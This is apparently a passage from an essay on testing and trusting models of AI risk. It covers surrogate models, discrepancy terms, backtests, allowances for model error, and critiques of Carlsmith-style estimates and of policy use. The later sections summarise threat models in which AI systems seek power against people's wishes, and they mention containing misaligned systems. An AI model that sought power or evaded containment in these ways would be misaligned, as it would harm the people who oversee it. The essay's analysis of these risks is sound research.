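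A modeller can also test the surrogate on a history simulated by a richer model that contains the suspected feedback. The modeller fits the surrogate to the early part of that history and scores its forecast of the rest.

Suppose that in the richer model AI capability A starts at 1, and that its growth rate rises with capability:

dA/dt = (ln 2) × A × (1 + cA)

If c is 0, capability doubles every year. A larger c means that AI systems contribute more to AI research. After t years,

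A = 2^t / [1 − (2^t − 1)c]

until the denominator reaches zero and capability becomes infinite. The surrogate assumes a constant growth rate, which the modeller sets to match capability at the start and after three years. The verdict is whether capability passes 100 by year six.

| c | Year 3, both models | Year 6, surrogate | Year 6, richer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.002 | 8.1 | 66 | 73 |
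| 0.005 | 8.3 | 69 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 8.6 | 74 | 173 |
| 0.02 | 9.3 | 87 | infinite before year 6 |

When c is 0.01, the surrogate is within 2 per cent of the richer model in years one and two but still gives the wrong verdict. Its verdict is wrong for every c between about 0.006 and 0.029. The modeller can therefore use this test to find how strong the omitted feedback has to be before the surrogate becomes unsafe to use, and other researchers can then try to measure whether the real feedback is that strong.

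Even a perfect model would make some errors on noisy data. The modeller should therefore also fit the richer model, which has the right equations, to the same early data and compare its score with the surrogate's.

A surrogate that passes the test when c is 0.002 could still fail badly if c is 0.01. It could also pass because the richer model leaves out the same feedback. As a safeguard, one team could build the richer model and another could fit the surrogate without seeing the richer model's equations.

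### Adding a term for what the model gets wrong

Instead of identifying the missing feedback, a modeller can estimate its effect from the surrogate's errors. In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan introduced a model discrepancy term for this purpose:

observation = surrogate(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x is the input, θ stands for the surrogate's parameters, and δ(x) is the discrepancy, the part of reality the surrogate misses at x. They modeled δ as a Gaussian process, the same kind of flexible curve that Dubourg and colleagues used as a surrogate.

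O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, uses a simple machine to illustrate the problem. The surrogate assumes that work is proportional to effort, but friction causes growing losses, so the actual work is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), where x is the effort. The true efficiency before these losses is 0.65. Fitting the surrogate without a discrepancy term to 11 observations, at efforts between 0.1 and 4, gives an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, the estimate is still too low at 0.571, but the standard deviation falls to 0.012, so the modeller is more confident in a wrong value. The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second.

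Even unlimited data from this range would give an efficiency of 0.565. The surrogate would then overestimate the work by 13 per cent at an effort of 6 and by 74 per cent at an effort of 20.

Adding the discrepancy term δ corrects the predictions within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, they are accurate and improve with more observations. More observations between 0 and 4 don't improve the predictions at an effort of 6, because the Gaussian process has no information about the discrepancy that far beyond the data. The forecast there reverts to the calibrated surrogate with a wide margin of error, which O'Hagan warns may still be too narrow.

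The data can't separate the surrogate's parameters, θ, from its discrepancy, δ, because for any value of θ some δ makes the surrogate's output plus δ fit perfectly. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that the parameters are right. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true parameter values in their example only when they started with realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. For the machine in their example, such assumptions might be that there is no loss at zero effort and that the loss grows with effort.

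A developer who can run the AI system can often avoid extrapolating. If a surrogate fitted to 20-step tasks has to predict failures on 200-step tasks, the developer can run some 200-step tasks and estimate the discrepancy there. But nobody can collect observations from a future in which AI systems do most AI research. To choose a realistic δ for that period, a forecaster would need to know roughly how the missing feedback grows, and could then add that feedback to the equations instead.

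### Backtests and predictions registered in advance

A backtest can expose an omitted feedback if the feedback has already had a noticeable effect. But Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) observed in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that models usually fit held-back data poorly, and that modellers then adjust the parameters until the fit is good, which makes the held-back data part of the calibration. The paper calls the result "forced empirical adequacy".

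Later checks of supposedly validated models support their suspicion. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological forecasts with what happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Such forecasts typically fail because the modellers misunderstand the system or don't anticipate a major change in it. In several cases, the modellers had also calibrated the model to a period too short to include the full range of natural conditions.

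Passing a backtest is weak evidence when a wrong model would probably pass too. Suppose a model with the right feedbacks would pass 95 per cent of the time, and a model without a crucial feedback would pass 80 per cent of the time because that feedback has hardly acted yet. If a forecaster initially considers the two models equally likely, a pass should raise their confidence in the first from 50 to only 54 per cent. A failure would be more informative, lowering it from 50 to 20 per cent. Barlas makes a similar point about standard statistical tests, in which failing to find a difference between model and reality is a weak result.

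Registering a prediction in advance means publishing the equations, parameters, forecast and pass mark before anyone collects the data, so that the modeller can't adjust the model afterwards. For AI tail risks, the most useful predictions concern intermediate quantities, because measuring these can show that a model is wrong before any catastrophe occurs.

Suppose that in one model developers keep halving a known kind of misbehaviour every four months, while in another, growing complexity lengthens this to six months. After a year, 12.5 per cent of the original misbehaviour should remain under the first model and 25 per cent under the second. Auditors could measure that difference long before anyone lost control of an AI system. If the first model's registered prediction would come true 95 per cent of the time when the model is right and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong, seeing it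 come true would raise a forecaster's confidence in the model from 50 to 83 per cent.

The prediction has to differ from those of rival models, unlike EleutherAI's postdiction about newer audits. Even then, a model could predict the intermediate quantity correctly because two errors cancel, or predict it for the right reasons but still lack a feedback that starts later. Modellers should therefore register predictions about several links in the causal chain and repeat the test as AI systems take over more work.

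### Whether anyone can verify such a model

Oreskes and colleagues argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, where people can independently establish that every component is correct. Natural systems are open because modellers don't fully know the inputs, their measurements depend on further assumptions, and outside events can intervene. They thought many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models probably couldn't be verified either.

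They illustrated the argument with a promise to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. Finding the writer at home doesn't prove that it is raining, since the writer may have stayed in anyway. Likewise, a match between forecast and observation doesn't prove the model is right, because a different model might have made the same forecast. They still thought observations could support a model to some degree, especially if it passed tests in very different circumstances. They saw models as mainly useful for guiding further research and challenging existing beliefs.

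Parker (2020) argued in *Model Evaluation* that even looking for partial support for a model as a whole is usually a mistake. Modellers know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, and confirming "the model" may lead people to trust results that those assumptions have distorted. She proposed testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. For repeated use, a model is adequate if a given kind of user, following a given method in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose with it.

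If the target can be run, a developer can directly test whether a surrogate is adequate for its purpose. For example, if the surrogate is meant to select prompts that are likely to make a chat model fail, the developer can run the chat model on 1,000 prompts that the surrogate selects and 1,000 chosen at random, then count the failures in each group. The surrogate could be adequate for finding failures even if its estimate of the total failure probability is wrong.

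Forecasters of the distant future have to use indirect tests. Parker describes how Haasnoot and colleagues evaluated a fast model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. They checked whether one component correctly indicated when past lake levels crossed thresholds for serious damage, compared results with those of more complex models, and asked experts whether the model's response to changes in the dikes seemed plausible. They concluded that the model was fit for its purpose, but Parker notes that they didn't explain why passing these checks was enough.

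Judging a model by its purpose can set too low a standard. Oreskes and colleagues criticised a proposal that models of nuclear waste sites need only be adequate for showing compliance with regulations, because this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They also asked who decides what counts as acceptable when modellers relax the performance standard. Parker allows evaluators to switch to an easier purpose, such as showing that an outcome is possible, when they can't tell whether a model is adequate for a harder one. That is reasonable if decision-makers understand the change. A model that is fit to show that oversight of AI could fail may be unfit to estimate the probability of failure. Stating the purpose and the pass mark before the test makes it harder to lower the standard unnoticed.

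The last column of the table marks what becomes unavailable when nobody can run the target.

| Test | Emulator of an AI system | Statistical extrapolation | Small feedback model | If nobody can run the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure check | Little causal structure to check | Little causal structure to check | Yes | Available |
| Extreme conditions | Yes, against real runs | Only for impossible values | Yes | Comparison with new extreme runs unavailable |
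| Switching feedbacks | Only if it includes feedbacks | No feedbacks to switch | Yes | Available |
| Search for breaking assumptions | Yes | Yes, over curve shapes and fitting periods | Yes | Search available; confirmation by a real run unavailable |
| Invented world | Yes, but real runs are better | Yes | Yes | Available |
| Discrepancy term | Yes, within the sampled inputs | Within the data | Within past data | Estimate for future conditions unavailable |
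| Backtest | Yes, on fresh runs | Yes | Yes, on a short record | Available for the past only |
| Registered intermediate prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Available after a wait |
| Registered prediction of the final outcome | Yes, except for catastrophes | Yes, if more runs can settle it | Only by waiting | Unavailable in time to prevent harm |

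## Turning a surrogate's output into a risk estimate

A surrogate can pass every test available to the modeller and still omit an important feedback. Its output is the risk assuming the model is sound, so an estimate of the actual risk also has to account for the chance that the model is unsound.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this allowance. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

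P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X if A). Suppose a model puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, there is a 1 per cent chance that its structure is wrong, and the risk in that case would be 1 per cent. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

or about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's own figure. About 99 per cent of the total comes from the possibility of model error. If further work inside the model brought its own figure down to zero, the total would fall by only 1 per cent, while halving the chance of structural error would almost halve it.

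The correction is this large only because the model's figure is so small. If the model gave 10 per cent, the total would be 9.9 per cent. The correction lowers very high forecasts. If a model gives 90 per cent, with a 30 per cent chance of structural error and a 20 per cent risk if there is such an error, the total is 69 per cent. Doubt about a model therefore nearly always raises a tiny probability, but it is not a general reason for pessimism.

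Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't imply that we must avoid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. They reason that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel. This argument doesn't apply to advanced AI, because researchers have described several mechanisms by which it could do great harm.

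Extremely small estimates deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The earlier calculation with 20 independent features also gave 10⁻⁴⁰. But if there were a one-in-a-million chance that 1 in 100 prompts activate all 20 features, the probability would be at least 10⁻⁸, and the 10⁻⁴⁰ would add almost nothing to it.

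### Defending the two extra numbers

Past errors give a rough lower limit for the chance that a model is unsound. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also examine a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk. The collider had already run for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the safety argument, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though no one could have observed its destruction.

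The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were working with well-tested theory, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. A small feedback model of AI development rests on much weaker theory. None of the five hydrological forecasts in the review that Oreskes and colleagues cited proved accurate, so a 1 per cent chance of structural error is surely too low for such a model. If the chance is 30 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, the total risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

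A modeller can make the judgement easier to criticise by dividing it up. Ord and colleagues ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate given the theory, and whether the calculation is correct. In EleutherAI's model of oversight, the theory is that misbehaviour passes from one generation of AI systems to the next, the model is the set of stocks and equations, and the calculation is the code. If someone gave these probabilities of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.99, the chance that all three hold would be 66 per cent. Checking the code again would then help little, because most of the doubt is about the equations.

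The estimate of the risk if the model is wrong is harder to defend, and Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what value to use for the Large Hadron Collider. One approach is to list the ways the model could be wrong. In the example above, the 1 per cent chance of structural error might consist of a 0.9 per cent chance of harmless errors and a 0.1 per cent chance of a missing reinforcing feedback that would raise the risk to 10 per cent. The average risk over all these errors is still 1 per cent, but nearly all of it comes from the missing feedback. A modeller can estimate the 10 per cent by adding that feedback to a richer model and running it, but can only use judgement to put a number on errors that nobody has thought of.

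The modeller can also work backwards from the total risk society will accept. If that limit is 1 in 100,000 and the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the risk when the model is wrong must be below about 0.09 per cent. Anyone who calls the system safe should then be able to argue for a figure that low.

Adding a second, independent model reduces the risk from model error much faster than refining the first. Suppose two models both estimate a risk of 1 in a million, each has a separate 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1 per cent if both are wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, so the total risk falls to about 2 in a million. But if half of each model's chance of error comes from a shared assumption, the chance that both are wrong is about 0.5 per cent, and the total risk is still about 5 in 100,000. The models of AI research that borrow values from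 one another have this weakness.

### Steps that stand or fall together

Many risk estimates multiply the probabilities of several steps. If six steps each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 per cent. If either all six happen or none do, it is 50 per cent. Partial dependence can also raise the result substantially. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong, and each step has a probability of 0.8 if they are weak and 0.2 if they are strong. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the chance of all six is 13 per cent if the steps are otherwise independent.

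Forecasters can avoid the error by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. If either all six steps happen or none do, the first has a probability of 0.5 and the other five each have a probability of 1, so multiplying them gives the correct answer of 0.5. The error occurs when a forecaster considers each step separately and assigns 0.5 to all six. Jackson and colleagues find that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and rarely justify the assumption. In their example, an AI model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection.

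The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the best-known argument of this form. In his account, catastrophe by 2070 requires that

- people can build AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation
- they have strong incentives to do so
- systems that don't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do
- some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage
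- this grows until humanity permanently loses power
- the loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about 5 per cent, which he later raised to about 10.

### Two disputed calculations

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted under the pseudonym Froolow, adapted these steps and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about them. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 per cent risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI if someone builds artificial general intelligence. The essay then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, drawing the answer for each step separately from the survey. Just over half of the worlds had a risk below 3 per cent, and about 5 per cent of them had a risk of at least 50 per cent. The geometric mean was 1.6 per cent, which the essay presented as the best estimate. It concluded that we probably live in a low-risk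 world.

A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so very low values pull it down strongly. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe and the other with a 30 per cent risk. The geometric mean is 1.7 per cent, but someone who doesn't know which world they live in faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the ordinary average. In the discussion under *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, one commenter defended averaging odds geometrically when combining several people's forecasts. That may be a good way to reconcile opinions about one event, but it doesn't give the chance of catastrophe across worlds with different risks.

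Another problem is that the essay draws the answer to each question separately, so it can combine an optimist's answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the next. Suppose there are two steps, and half the respondents answer 10 per cent to both while the other half answer 90 per cent to both. Separate draws give an average risk of 25 per cent, with a quarter of the worlds at 1 per cent. Keeping each person's answers together gives an average of 41 per cent, with half the worlds at 1 per cent and half at 81. This kind of correlation raises both the average risk and the share of low-risk worlds. The essay concedes that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the example it gives, correlation would lower the risk, because the route that makes advanced AI possible might also make it easier to align.

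It also assumes that only one dangerous system is ever built. If each system carried an independent 3 per cent risk, ten would carry a combined risk of about 26 per cent. More fundamentally, the spread of answers in a survey measures how much the respondents disagree, which may not match the range of ways the world could be. The essay is more useful for deciding what to investigate. In its simulations, setting aside deliberate misuse, the question that best separated safe worlds from dangerous ones was whether people could contain a misaligned system.

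*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's argument into a model in which users can change each probability. With the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, the model gives a median risk of 9.15 per cent. It also reproduces the effect in Froolow's essay. As the uncertainty around Carlsmith's original numbers grows, the median risk falls from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent. The mean hardly changes, so the modellers call the apparent fall in risk an illusion.

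Their own model leaves out correlations too, as they acknowledge. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, the average of the product is

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Setting it to zero understates the mean when the same people, or the same facts about the world, make several steps more likely.

A larger objection is that Carlsmith's argument requires six things to go wrong, while other writers think catastrophe will follow unless several things go right. With six independent steps at even odds, the first structure gives a risk of 1.6 per cent and the second 98.4 per cent. The modellers are uncertain which structure is right and propose comparing both. Participants in a later workshop also doubted that every route to catastrophe passes through Carlsmith's steps. For example, an AI system might gain power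 by entirely legitimate means, without first causing the trillion dollars of damage that the model treats as an intermediate stage.

Users can partly allow for the model's possible failure by mixing its result with an "outside view", such as the record of past predictions about technology. If Carlsmith's steps give 5 per cent, the outside view gives 1 per cent, and the user gives the steps three times as much weight, the result is 4 per cent. With equal weights it is 3 per cent. The weights show how much the user doubts the model, but both they and the outside figure still come from the user's judgement.

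### How AI risk modellers now handle the problem

Engineers have long estimated the risk of a nuclear accident by combining the failure rates of valves, pumps and other parts. A neural network has no comparable parts, and it can fail in ways its designers never listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

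Bands discourage false precision, but they widen quickly when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. If two independent steps each have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the probability of both lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The true probability can also fall outside the band if the assessors have missed a pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, which amounts to adding the second term of the model-failure formula by judgement.

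*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the missing pathways. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. In its method, one team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each is and how much it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The US government has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of caesium.

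In the simplest version of the model, the expected yearly loss from a scenario is its yearly probability multiplied by its average cost. A forecaster who counts only past events gives an unprecedented cyberattack an expected loss of zero. If underwriters put its probability at 1 in 1,000 a year and its cost at 500 billion dollars, the expected loss is 500 million dollars a year. The underwriters' numbers may be poor, but the estimate of zero also rests on an assumption, that the attack cannot happen.

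Carpenter and colleagues argue that the writers and the underwriters should be independent. This seems wise, because a vivid story can seem more probable to the person who wrote it, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. The process can also reduce exaggerated fears when it shows that a frightening idea needs many unlikely steps. But it cannot give a probability to catastrophes nobody has imagined, and a scenario that ends with the initial damage may omit the feedbacks that would make the damage grow.

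Jackson and colleagues identified coverage as an open problem in 2026. A model that includes only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk. This bound can show that the risk exceeds a limit, if the modeller hasn't overestimated the risk from the included scenarios. Showing that the risk is below the limit requires an upper bound.

They also warn that adding detail to a model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They favour running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Modellers in those fields can weight each model by how well it has predicted past events. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risks, so an average of the models depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Using AI systems as simulated experts would be cheaper than recruiting people, but their estimates could share the biases of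 the systems under assessment.

### Whether such estimates should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of existential risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with the record of small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones. There is no similar past event or tested theory for extinction caused by AI, so estimates of its probability are guesses. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records.

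A forecaster's record doesn't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give different forecasts for only 1 event in 100. On those events their logarithmic scores, the usual measure, differ by about 0.01, so the average difference over all events is about 0.0001. It would take around 100 million forecasts to distinguish a gap this small from random variation. By contrast, a forecaster who gives 1 in a million to events that happen 1 per cent of the time would probably be found out within about 300 such forecasts. Forecasters who care about their scores therefore have a reason to err on the high side.

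Narayanan and Kapoor add that we can't use a model to estimate the chance that it is wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that an argument can't fully account for its own possible failure, but conclude that decision-makers should make a rough allowance for it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such rough figures when people have to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, for example, judged the risk without large statistical trials.

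Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and an unexplained guess isn't one. They recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work if the risk is high.

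Modellers answer that writing the assumptions down lets people argue about them. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a dispute over how to decommission oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options. The example is encouraging, but engineers and biologists could study the platforms directly, whereas the most disputed assumptions about AI concern systems that nobody has built.

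How much accuracy a policy needs depends on its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10 trillion dollars and a policy would halve its probability, p. The policy is worth adopting if

p × 0.5 × 10 trillion dollars > cost of the policy

A policy that costs 1 billion dollars is worth adopting if p is above 1 in 5,000, and both medians from the tournament are above that. A policy that costs 100 billion dollars is worth adopting only if p is above 2 per cent, which is below the experts' median but above the forecasters'. Evidence that the probability is above a low threshold is enough to justify cheap precautions, but expensive restrictions, insurance premiums and legal limits on acceptable risk all need a probability that is roughly correct.

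To choose between precautions, we only need to rank them correctly. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different figures for yearly damage but still rank one intervention above another. That agreement is useful unless both models leave out the same thing. The earlier example was a model that gives a risk of 1 in a million and has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. A safeguard that halves the risk inside the model lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 in 10 million. An emergency shutdown plan that halves the risk if the model is wrong lowers it by about 5 in 100,000, which is a hundred times as much. Yet the model would rank the plan last because it would show no benefit from it.

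A warning doesn't require a probability of catastrophe, as long as something observable changes before the harm becomes irreversible. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that much of the value of these forecasts to policymakers comes from identifying such precursors. A warning should be judged by how often it fails to appear before a bad outcome and how often it appears before a good one. EleutherAI's test of observed misbehaviour could be good enough to trigger an extra audit, but it probably raises too many false alarms to justify stopping all AI development.
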